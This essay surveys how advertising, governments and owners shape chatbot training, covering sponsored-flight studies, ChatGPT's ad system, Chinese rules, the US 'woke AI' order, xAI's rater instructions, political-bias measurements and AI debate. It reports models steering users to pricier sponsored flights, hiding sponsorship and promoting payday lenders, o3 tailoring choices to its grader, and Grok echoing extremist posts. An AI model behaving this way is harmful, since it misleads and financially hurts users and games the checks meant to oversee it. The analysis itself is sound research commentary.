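A company can also get a model to favour advertisers by instructing it to, without training it. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models the role of a flight-booking assistant. The system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, encouraged but did not require it to favour certain airlines. The model had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at about half the price.

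Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

In a second test, the user had already chosen an airline that was not a sponsor, but most models still often brought up the sponsored alternative. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stopovers. But when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, and left out the price 21% of the time. They favoured the sponsor by selecting which facts to mention, much as the tobacco industry's pamphlet selected which genuine studies to cite.

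The most worrying test involved a user in financial trouble. Ten of the models were prompted to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost, when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus suggested them in at most 1% of conversations, and every other model did so in at least 60%. Claude's result shows that a model can accept a sponsor's instructions in general and still refuse a harmful one.

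Meta, which sells advertising, was among the study's funders. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) independently repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models and two OpenAI models from the original study, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, and the OpenAI models 53.0%.

They then added a sentence or so to the user's message:

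| Addition to the user's message | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The last request nearly eliminated the effect, but besides asking for a table, it told the model to choose the cheapest flight, and the sponsored flight was always the more expensive one. The result shows that users who know what they want can override a sponsor's instructions. It is weaker evidence about users who want advice on what to look for, such as someone choosing between two supplements.

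Payday lenders were the exception that Maier and colleagues considered most important for policy. The open-weight models promoted them in 958 of 1,000 conversations and the OpenAI models in all 200. These counts may be too high, because the software searched for lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan" and would also have counted warnings against such loans. The team read 30 replies and estimated the overcount at under 2%, but 30 replies are too few to establish a figure that low. They tried the added requests only on flights, and argue that someone in financial distress is unlikely to compare options anyway.

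The absolute rates are also uncertain. Three LLM judges that graded the same replies put the sponsored rate for flights at 47%, 65% and 71%. But the request for a table reduced it to under 2% according to all three.

The replication also shows how instructions differ from training. Maier and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo what commission the booking site would earn. Raising it from 1% to 20% changed the rate of sponsored recommendations by at most seven percentage points, whereas making the user much richer raised the rate by about 80 points. The model was following an instruction to favour sponsors, and the amount they paid made little difference. In LLM-Auction, the bids also had no effect on the model's output until it was trained to follow them. A user's request can compete with an instruction in the prompt, but nobody has tested whether it can compete with a preference trained into the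 model.

### What readers want from ads

Developers who want people to rate ads, as well as click on them, need to know what those ratings would reward. For *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 18,576 judgements from 12 students and researchers. They kept the question, answer and advertised product the same, but placed the ad before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it, and showed each ad both with and without a "Sponsored" label.

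The annotators compared two versions at a time. Ai and colleagues fitted a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties, and turned the results into scores that add up to one across the four positions, so a position that people neither favoured nor disliked would score about 0.25.

| Position and label | Overall preference | Likelihood of clicking |
|---|---|---|
| Late in the answer, no label | 0.352 | 0.199 |
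| After the answer, no label | 0.281 | 0.325 |
| Late in the answer, labelled | 0.252 | not the highest |
| After the answer, labelled | 0.364 | 0.369 |

When the ad was unlabelled, readers preferred it blended into the later part of the answer, but once they knew it was an ad, they preferred it at the end. A developer who trained on ratings of unlabelled ads would therefore teach the model to hide them in its answers. This would happen even if the raters disapproved of hidden advertising, because they would only be choosing the version that read better.

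Labels also removed a conflict between the two kinds of feedback. People liked labelled ads best at the end of the answer and were also most likely to click them there, whereas the position they liked best for unlabelled ads was not the one where they were most likely to click. Labelling is therefore useful to the developer as well as the reader, although the clicks were hypothetical, since annotators said which ad they would click if they had to choose one.

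*Ads that Talk Back*, by Ai and colleagues, reports that its 179 participants often failed to recognise personalised ads in a chatbot's answers and sometimes preferred answers with undisclosed ads. The 2024 preprint also reports that telling models to include ads reduced their performance on some benchmarks by about 2%.

Models can learn these preferences. Ai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict the annotators' choices, and its accuracy rose from 37% to 56% for unlabelled ads and from 40% to 51% for labelled ones. Random guessing would score 33% in both cases. The trained model beat eight leading models without this training, which on average changed their verdicts between about a quarter and a third of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the two versions. All but one of the eight preferred the ad at the end whether or not it had a label, so a developer who used them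 in place of people would miss the effect of labelling.

The benchmark is evidence about what a model would learn from preference data on ads. It cannot show whether advertising makes answers less truthful, because Ai and colleagues deliberately kept the answers the same.

### How ads beside an answer could still affect training

A developer can keep ads out of its answers and still train on their effects, most directly through clicks. A person told that their old phone is fine has little reason to click on an ad for a new one. Suppose 5% of people advised to buy a phone click on an ad beside the answer, compared with 1% of people advised to keep the one they have. One version of a model advises 70% of users to buy, and another advises 90%. Their overall click rates are 3.8% and 4.6%, so the second version earns about 21% more from the same ads. If the company released whichever version earned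 more, it would select for advising people to buy, even though no advertiser had influenced any answer.

Retention could have a similar effect. A company that shows ads to its free users earns nothing from those who leave. In April 2025, before it sold any ads, OpenAI used daily return rates and thumbs-up ratings when it chose its flattering GPT-4o update. Advertising gives it another financial reason to value those measures.

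Sponsors' instructions to one model could influence the training of another through customer ratings. Suppose an operator's prompt makes a model recommend sponsored airlines 60% of the time, and customers rate their conversations without seeing a cheaper flight. If a developer removed the sponsor's instructions from the highly rated conversations and trained a new model to imitate them, that model could learn to favour the same airlines. This could happen even if customers rated sponsored and unsponsored recommendations equally, because the sponsored ones would be more common in the data. Training on comparisons would have this effect only if customers rated sponsored recommendations higher.

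Each route depends on a choice by the developer, who could exclude conversations with ads from training and ignore ad revenue when comparing models. None of the studies above found a company using clicks on ads to train the model that writes its answers.

### How ChatGPT chooses its ads

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026. ChatGPT shows them to logged-in adults on the free tier and on Go, a cheap subscription. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) says the ad revenue supports wider access to the chatbot, and free users can turn the ads off in exchange for fewer messages. By August, OpenAI had launched the ads in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that the programme now covers 89 countries and that annualised revenue had reached $1 billion by the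 end of August.

When the test began, OpenAI said it would show the most relevant ad first if several advertisers matched a conversation. OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* now describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction". Advertisers set the most they will pay for a click or for a thousand views, and OpenAI suggests starting at $3 to $5 a click.

In the usual form of such an auction, the system scores each ad by multiplying its bid by its relevance, and the winner pays just enough to match the runner-up's score. Suppose one advertiser bids $5 with a relevance of 0.4 and another bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8. Their scores are 2.0 and 2.4, so the second wins and pays $2.50, because $2.50 × 0.8 = 2.0. LLM-Auction similarly multiplies bid by click rate, but uses the result to determine which answers the model learns to give rather than which ad appears beside an answer.

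According to EconoTimes, ads and replies come from separate systems, so a fault in the advertising service does not delay an answer. The advertising system turns the conversation into search queries to find possible ads, and a specially trained language model also suggests some. The system can also use past chats and ad interactions. OpenAI says it does not give advertisers access to conversations, only totals such as views and clicks.

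Companies such as Adobe and Criteo help advertisers manage their budgets and bids, but OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* says only OpenAI's system decides which ads to show. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* describes the same arrangement for two more ad-technology firms.

### OpenAI's promise and what outsiders can check

OpenAI's central promise is that "ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". Fidji Simo, then its head of applications, made the promise in January 2026. PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* recounts that it followed reports the previous month that OpenAI's models could prioritise sponsored content. OpenAI also says it optimises answers for helpfulness, labels every ad and keeps ads visually separate from answers. In March it reported "no impact on consumer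 trust metrics".

Unchanged trust is weak evidence that the answers are unbiased, because people may not notice when advice gets worse. In its statement, OpenAI does not say whether it considers ad clicks or revenue when it trains models or chooses which ones to release.

Outsiders can partly check OpenAI's account that ads are separate from ChatGPT's answers. The researcher Buchodi captured ChatGPT's network traffic from mobile users who had agreed to take part. According to the summary of Buchodi's *Technical breakdown of OpenAI's ChatGPT advertising platform and attribution system*, the ads arrive in the same data stream as the answer. AI Beat (2026) describes them as distinct objects interspersed with the model's text. This fits OpenAI's account, but it cannot show what influenced the text.

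Buchodi also found that encrypted tokens link a click on an ad to the products a user later views on the advertiser's site. OpenAI therefore collects the kind of outcome data that a system like LLM-Auction would need. Companies normally collect such data to measure whether ads work, so collecting it does not show that OpenAI trains ChatGPT's answers on it.

*Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees ads on the free and low-cost tiers. *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that the ads are poorly matched to conversations. Such audits can reveal problems with the ads, but they don't settle whether ChatGPT's answers are independent of advertisers.

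If ChatGPT answered the same questions with different recommendations depending on whether the user saw ads, that would suggest that something about the advertising tier had affected the answers. But if both tiers use the same model, this comparison would miss any bias from training, which would appear in both. To look for that bias, researchers could track how often successive models recommend a brand before and after it starts advertising, and compare it with similar brands that never advertise. Even then, models might recommend a brand more often because its products had improved or because more people were writing about it. OpenAI could settle the question more directly by letting an outside auditor inspect its training rewards and release criteria.

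In February, OpenAI kept ads in ChatGPT away from sensitive or regulated topics such as health and politics. By August it allowed some health and finance ads, and Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, counted four changes to the rules since March. OpenAI expanded the ads as it had said it would when its safeguards improved, but the change brings ads closer to subjects on which users find it hard to check the advice they receive.

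### Rivals for and against ads

AI companies disagree about whether advertising belongs in a chatbot. In October 2024, Sam Altman called the combination "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort" for OpenAI's business, according to Localogy's *Ads Arrive in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI now argues that ads let it offer better free and cheap versions, and can help people find useful products when they are already deciding what to buy. The first argument has some force, since a subscription-only chatbot would exclude people who cannot afford it. But Wu and colleagues point out that advertising could give those people a less helpful assistant than paying customers get.

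Google put ads in the AI-written summaries above its desktop search results in May 2025. Maier and colleagues note that it had extended them to 11 more countries by December. *LLM Ads Explained* (2026), a practitioner's guide, reports that Microsoft shows ads in its Copilot assistant, while the AI search company Perplexity has stopped running them.

Anthropic criticised ads in AI products in a Super Bowl commercial in February 2026. It competes with OpenAI, so it had a commercial reason to do this. Refusing ads removes pressure from advertisers on the reward. But a company that depends on subscriptions still needs customers to renew, and they may renew because the chatbot is useful or because it tells them what they want to hear.

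## Governments and owners that set political terms for training

Governments and owners can demand influence over a chatbot's answers, while advertisers have to pay for it. China regulates every company that offers a chatbot to its public. The US government sets conditions for the models it buys. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, writes instructions for its own raters. All three say they want the truth, so the details of what they reward and forbid matter more than the stated aim.

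### China: approved labels and required refusals

The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023. Article 4 requires services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion of state power or harms the country's image, among other things. Article 8 requires developers to give the people who label training data clear rules that comply with the Measures, train them, and check samples of their work.

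The Measures also require developers to take effective steps to make their training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. A draft from April 2023 would have required the generated content itself to be "true and accurate". The final text requires only effective measures to improve its accuracy, but it kept the political bans absolute.

A technical standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), turns these duties into procedures. It separates functional labelling, which teaches a model to perform tasks, from security labelling, which teaches it what to avoid. Functional labels should be truthful and accurate, and developers need only check samples of them. A reviewer must approve every security label. Before launch, the developer also tests the model:

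| Test | Questions in the test bank | Result required |
|---|---|---|
| Answers covering 31 listed risks | at least 2,000 | at least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | at least 500 | at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer, including some on China's political system and history | at least 500 | at most 5% refused |

Because of the last test, developers can't pass the other two by making a model refuse everything political. The model has to discuss China's political system acceptably. Inaccuracy is also one of the 31 risks, but the standard requires only 20 test questions for it, compared with 50 for each political risk. The standard describes accuracy partly as agreement with mainstream understanding, which is a poor guide to the truth where the state restricts what people can publish. A national standard based on this one took effect in November 2025.

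The Chinese government influences the training signal through the raters' instructions and the decision to release a model. Its rules call for both accuracy and acceptable opinions, but they forbid even true statements that harm the country's image.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked Chinese and foreign models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused more often, and their answers were shorter and more often inaccurate. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. The centre has an interest in that comparison, since it was assessing a foreign competitor. Neither comparison isolates the effect of human feedback, because Chinese models may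 also learn from censored text or have filters added after training.

### The US order: truth and neutrality as contract terms

President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) on 23 July 2025. Under this executive order, federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them not to "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

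The first principle requires accuracy. The second is harder to classify because the order's definition of DEI includes more than the suppression or distortion of facts about race or sex, which would fail any test of accuracy. It also includes the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A model could discuss the evidence for and against unconscious bias with complete accuracy and still incorporate the concept. The order also names no ideology associated with the political right.

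The neutrality principle is more permissive than it sounds. A developer may build in a partisan judgement if the user asks for it or can easily find out about it, and can comply by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. The order also states that the government should hesitate to regulate models sold on the private market.

Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies how to apply the order. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies. His memo restates the neutrality principle but omits the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask sellers for basic documentation. They may also ask about bias test results, training that affects factual accuracy, and changes made to comply with another government's rules. That last question would cover a model adapted to China's rules. Sellers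 who refuse to correct violations can lose their contracts. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

The order mainly affects which model a developer releases, since a developer that wants federal contracts has a reason to prefer a version that meets the order's terms. It does not put the government in charge of hiring raters or writing their instructions. A developer could comply by using a separate system prompt for government customers, but if it retrained its main model instead, the change would affect everyone who uses that model.

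Federal agencies must let their staff report answers that violate the principles, and must ask sellers for a way to receive those reports. If a developer trained on the reports, federal employees would become raters, and their reports would reflect whatever their managers regarded as a violation. There is no published evidence that a developer has done this.

The government has since softened some of the terms. A new contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many agencies, took effect on 19 October 2026, ahead of formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on building in partisan judgements. Sellers must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy and objectivity. But the government can still test for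 "unsolicited ideological content" and may suspend a model at any time. A June draft allowed suspension only until the seller fixed the problem.

Critics of the earlier drafts were relieved but still had concerns. In Will's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that officials could call any content they dislike "ideological" and refuse to work with its maker. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks an official could still use the clause to pressure a seller, but has less scope to do so than before.

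The Pentagon has kept the original language. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo of 20 October that requires compliance with the White House directives and gives purchasing staff template contract terms.

Nobody has isolated the order's effect on a model. *EconEvals* (2025) cites an OpenAI study that found less liberal bias in the GPT-5 series than in earlier models. In that study, *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025), OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction". OpenAI was measuring its own product, and it may have wanted to reassure users, the government or both.

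### xAI: what the owner tells its tutors

xAI calls the people who write and grade answers for Grok "tutors". In February 2025 Business Insider reported, from internal documents and interviews with workers, that xAI had told tutors to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture" in Grok's answers. The documents also told them that Grok should avoid raising subjects such as racism and Islamophobia unless the user did. Some workers thought they were training a right-wing alternative to ChatGPT.

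These instructions are the most direct of the three interventions, because they specify what raters should penalise. A tutor looking for an ideology rather than for errors might catch a false claim that other raters accepted because it suited their views, or might mark down a true claim because of who usually makes it.

xAI says it wants Grok to seek the truth. The system prompt it published in May 2025 told Grok to be extremely sceptical, not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media, and to hold to "truth-seeking and neutrality". In early July xAI added an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler on X, Musk's social network. xAI removed the instruction, apologised, and blamed a software change for making Grok echo users' extremist posts.

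The New York Times tested Grok that summer on 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. By 11 July, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly social questions. Most of the changes the newspaper traced were to the system prompt, so its results show that an owner can shift a finished model's politics by instructing it, but not what effect the tutors' ratings had.

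A model may also pick up an owner's views without any tutor rewarding them. In July 2025 Simon Willison documented Grok 4 searching for Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. xAI explained that the model had no opinion of its own, so it looked for what the company or Musk had said. xAI then changed the model's instructions to prevent this. OpenAI's o3 did something somewhat similar in the experiment described earlier, when it adjusted its choices after reading about its grader's preferences.

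### Whether existing feedback leans left

Supporters of the US order argue that training was already political and that the government is asking developers to correct it. When he signed the order, Trump said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). The order gives more concrete examples, including an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings.

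There is good evidence that people see a political slant in models' answers. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed more than 10,000 Americans answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the questions as left-leaning, so the result is hard to dismiss as Republican suspicion of technology companies. But the study measured how answers looked to readers, and an accurate answer can look slanted if the evidence favours one party's position. A developer that trained a model on such ratings would reward answers for looking balanced, which is another form of persuasiveness.

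Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, looked for a slant in the data itself. They used language models to classify documents from the training sets of three open models. For one of them, OLMo 3, they could examine several stages:

| OLMo 3 training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, main stage | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
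| Pre-training, later stage | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| Example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Preference data | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

The imbalance was largest after pre-training, which supports the claim that feedback leans left. However, the count does not show whether the preferred response in each pair leaned further left than the rejected one, and a reward model would learn a preference only from that difference. Ceron and colleagues also found that most of the models already took left-leaning positions before post-training. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the training data correlated at 0.88 with the models' positions.

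If much of the slant comes from pre-training, neutral feedback will not remove it. Suppose a model gives a left-leaning answer to a question 70% of the time and a right-leaning one 30% of the time, and raters prefer each equally often. The reward gap is zero, so training leaves the split at 70 to 30. To reach an even split at β = 5, the reward must favour the right-leaning answer by ln(7/3)/5 ≈ 0.17 points, which means that raters prefer it in about 54% of comparisons. This would look like a correction to someone who inspected only the model's answers, but someone who inspected only the preference data would see raters favouring the right.

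*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models also keep some of the values of the language models they start from. The researchers used ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma to score every possible one-word answer to questions such as what is "the greatest thing ever". Those built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and those built on Gemma to words about relationships, such as "love". The difference persisted when the researchers trained reward models on identical preference data. These values do not correspond to left and right, but the result means that a slant in a reward model does not prove that its raters had the same slant.

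*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that the bias comes from developers' usual goals of making models helpful, honest and harmless, which rest on moral assumptions that correlate strongly with left-leaning principles. If so, even a rater who carefully follows fair instructions will tend to push a model left. Supporters and critics of the order would then be disagreeing about whether harmlessness is a political position.

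### Reward models trained on facts

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested whether a reward for truth alone would be politically neutral. They began with three existing reward models trained on human preferences, which they used to score 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. All three models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average.

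Those models had learned from subjective choices, so the team next trained its own on true and false statements. The four datasets covered encyclopedia facts, school science, common misconceptions and obvious facts about the world. The team removed the political content it found, which made up about 2% of one dataset and under 1% of the others. It then trained three sizes of Pythia, an open language model, on each dataset. Eleven of the 12 resulting models still favoured the left-leaning statements, and larger models usually favoured them more.

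Fulay and colleagues tested whether true statements and left-leaning ones merely share a style, such as using fewer negative words, by training a model that could learn only short word sequences. It reproduced the slant on the dataset of obvious facts but not on the other three, so style does not explain most of the result. They did not determine the cause.

The results by topic don't fit well with the explanation that left-leaning statements are more often true. If truth were responsible, the slant should be particularly strong on climate change, where one side disputes well-established science. But in the models trained on facts, the extra slant on climate change was too small to distinguish from zero. It was largest on labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values. On the death penalty and taxation, the models favoured the right-leaning statements.

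Pre-training is another possible cause. Ceron and colleagues found 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in the Pile, the text collection used to train Pythia. A Pythia model trained to score plain facts has to rely on other associations when it scores an opinion about unions, and it may have learned those from the Pile. Fulay and colleagues did not vary the pre-training data, so their experiment cannot rule this out. But they cite earlier research in which base models leaned right and moved left only with further training, the opposite of what Ceron and colleagues found.

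Their result shows that a government could demand a reward based purely on facts and still get a model that many voters would consider partisan. It is a weak argument for either side, because it does not show that the facts favour the left or that the people who compiled the datasets were biased.

### How the test changes the slant

How far models seem to lean also depends heavily on the test. The Washington Post asked six models political questions in 2026 and classified their answers by whether they gave arguments from the left, the right or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 80% of GPT-5.5's answers gave only left-leaning arguments, compared with 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, including on trans rights, where its position matched Musk's. The Decoder takes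 this as a sign of deliberate intervention, though agreement on one topic could have other causes.

The newspaper had limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports what happened when its author relaxed the conditions:

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
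|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post's result | 80% | 43% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No special instructions at all | 34% | 9% |
| Fringe questions also removed | 16% | 0% |

The fringe questions included whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources, an idea few Republicans would endorse. Removing them was reasonable, but it left the last row with a narrower set of questions than the others. The remaining answers still showed a slant. Language models, with some checks by the author, judged 67% of GPT-5.5's answers and 16% of Claude's to be at least slightly left of centre overall.

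Models' apparent political leanings also depend on the test in Swiss data. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compares models' answers to a voting-advice questionnaire with their positions on referendums. Agreement with the Social Democrats was 37 percentage points lower on the referendums, while agreement with the centre-right Liberals was only six points lower. These sizes are uncertain because the two scales differ, according to the paper.

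Anthropic's test instead measured whether a model treats mirrored requests from the two political sides equally well. eWeek's *Anthropic* reports scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94 to 95% for two Claude models, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic designed the test and sells Claude, but its own models did not score highest.

None of these tests measures accuracy. A model could present both sides of every question and still get the facts wrong, or present only one side because the other has no evidence. A government that tests for slant can choose among several measures, and its choice can decide which models pass.

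### When the facts are in dispute

In June 2025 Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk replied that this was "objectively false", accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and said xAI was working on it. Suppose xAI then told its tutors to mark that answer down. Whether this would correct an error depends on which attacks count as political, whether to count incidents or deaths, and who decides the attackers' motives. People who distrust the researchers who compile such figures will not accept the figures as an answer.

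The earlier example of a 70-to-30 split shows why the model's behaviour cannot reveal whether training made it more accurate. Raters who prefer the less common answer 54% of the time will bring the split to 50 to 50. This raises accuracy from 30% to 50% if the common answer was false, and lowers it from 70% to 50% if that answer was true. The feedback, the training and the change in the model are the same in both cases.

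An outsider who doesn't know the facts can sometimes recognise corruption by reading the instructions. China's ban on harming the country's image applies whether or not a statement is true, so it will penalise some true statements. The same objection applies to the part of the US order that treats a concept as a bias and to telling tutors to look for an ideology, but not to the order's truth-seeking principle, which any honest developer could adopt. Someone still has to decide which answers are true, though, and where the two parties trust different sources, an official correcting a falsehood can give the same instruction and reason as one imposing a viewpoint.

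## Courts and debate: when rewarding persuasion can serve truth

Courts often have to settle facts between two parties who trust different sources. In an adversarial trial, each lawyer's job is to persuade, not to find out what happened. Defenders of this system argue that persuasion serves the truth when the opponents have equal standing and a judge or jury with no stake in the result decides between them. This is a serious objection to the thesis, because a feedback supplier could set up the same contest between AI models.

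### When opposing interests bring out the facts

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, study parties who can withhold facts from a decision-maker but cannot invent them. A sophisticated decision-maker who knows the subject and what the parties want may need only one of them to learn the truth. For example, a wary buyer will assume the worst about a used car if the seller won't mention its mileage. An unsophisticated decision-maker learns only what somebody tells them, as Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) explain in *Sequential Advocacy*. Even this person can learn the truth if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. The condition, as Gentzkow and Kamenica state it, is that whatever the truth is, at least one party must want it known.

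In the tobacco simulation described earlier, twenty scientists each try the better treatment ten times, and a propagandist shows the policymaker only the five or so studies with more failures than successes. Suppose the policymaker's only other source is an opponent, who shows only the ten or so studies with more successes than failures. The remaining studies have five successes and five failures each, so they would not change the policymaker's belief. The policymaker ends up believing exactly what someone who had read all 20 studies would, although both sources were selective.

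This stops working if one side has far fewer resources. On average, the opponent's studies contain about 36 more successes than failures, and the propagandist's about 16 more failures than successes. If the opponent can deliver only a third of its studies, its surplus of successes falls to about 12, which is too small to offset the propagandist's 16 extra failures, and the policymaker drifts towards the false belief. It also stops working if either side can invent studies that the policymaker cannot tell from real ones.

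Opponents' interests can also align against the decision-maker. Two companies that sell sleep supplements will gladly expose the flaws in each other's trials. But if no supplement works, neither company wants customers to know, so competition between them will not reveal it.

### Paying for the search

Milgrom and Roberts assume that the parties already have the facts. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) consider how to get someone to look for the facts. As Beniers and colleagues describe the argument, decisions are easier to verify than evidence, so an employer has to pay investigators according to the decision that results.

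Suppose an investigator can search for evidence for expanding a project and for evidence for cancelling it, and each search succeeds half the time. If only one search succeeds, the project is expanded or cancelled accordingly. If both succeed or both fail, the project stays as it is. Doing both searches leads to a change half the time (2 × 0.5 × 0.5), but so does doing only one, so a bonus for change gives the investigator no reason to do the second search. A bonus for no change would be worse, because the investigator could earn it by doing nothing.

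Suppose two advocates search for evidence on opposite sides, and each earns a bonus only if the decision goes their way. An advocate who searches wins 25% of the time, by finding evidence when the opponent finds none, and an advocate who doesn't search never wins. A bonus of four times the cost of searching is just enough to make both search.

Like the single investigator, a model trained on approval gains nothing by finding a reason to doubt its own answer. An opposing model would gain by finding one. However, the version of the theory that Beniers and colleagues analyse assumes that nobody can forge or conceal evidence. It also does not show how often real courts reach the right verdict.

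### Whether listeners can tell good arguments from bad

Both theories depend on a judge who can use what the advocates provide. In *Why do humans reason?*, Mercier and Sperber (2011) argue that human reasoning evolved mainly for producing and evaluating arguments. When people argue, they look for support for their own view, which would explain confirmation bias. But as listeners they have an interest in not being misled, so they consider how far to trust the speaker and whether a claim fits what they already believe. On this account, biased advocates can still inform an audience, because the audience looks for flaws that the advocates don't want to find in their own case.

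Checking a claim against existing beliefs works poorly on unfamiliar subjects. In the experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), a single AI model's true and false positions were equally persuasive to people who started out unsure. False positions did relatively worse only when the person was already confident of the truth, and only about 12% of initial answers were both correct and held with at least 90% confidence.

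### AI debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through this kind of contest. Two agents play a zero-sum game in which they take turns making short statements about a question, and a human then judges which agent gave the most true, useful information.

Debate is meant to let a judge settle questions they could never have answered alone. Even if an answer depends on thousands of steps, the opponent attacks the step it considers weakest, the first agent defends that step, and the dispute narrows until the judge can check what remains. Irving and colleagues support this with an analogy from the theory of computation. A judge who can quickly check a written proof can settle the problems in a class called NP, while one who hears a perfectly played debate can settle those in PSPACE, which most computer scientists believe is much larger.

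The proposal included a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. A classifier given only six pixels of an image identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two competing agents chose the pixels, it was correct 88.9% of the time.

Whether lying helps a debater win depends on how often the opponent exposes it. Suppose an honest argument wins half the time, while one with an invented fact wins 70% of the time if nobody exposes the invention and 10% if somebody does. Lying then improves the debater's chances only if the opponent exposes fewer than a third of inventions. Without an opponent, lying would improve those chances unless the judge caught enough inventions unaided.

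### More persuasion and more accurate verdicts

The best evidence for the objection comes from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024). Judges chose between a right and a wrong answer to questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. In some tests, two models that had read the story argued for different answers over three rounds. In others, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Software marked whether each quotation the models used came from the story.

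| Judges | No help | Single adviser | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% correct | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

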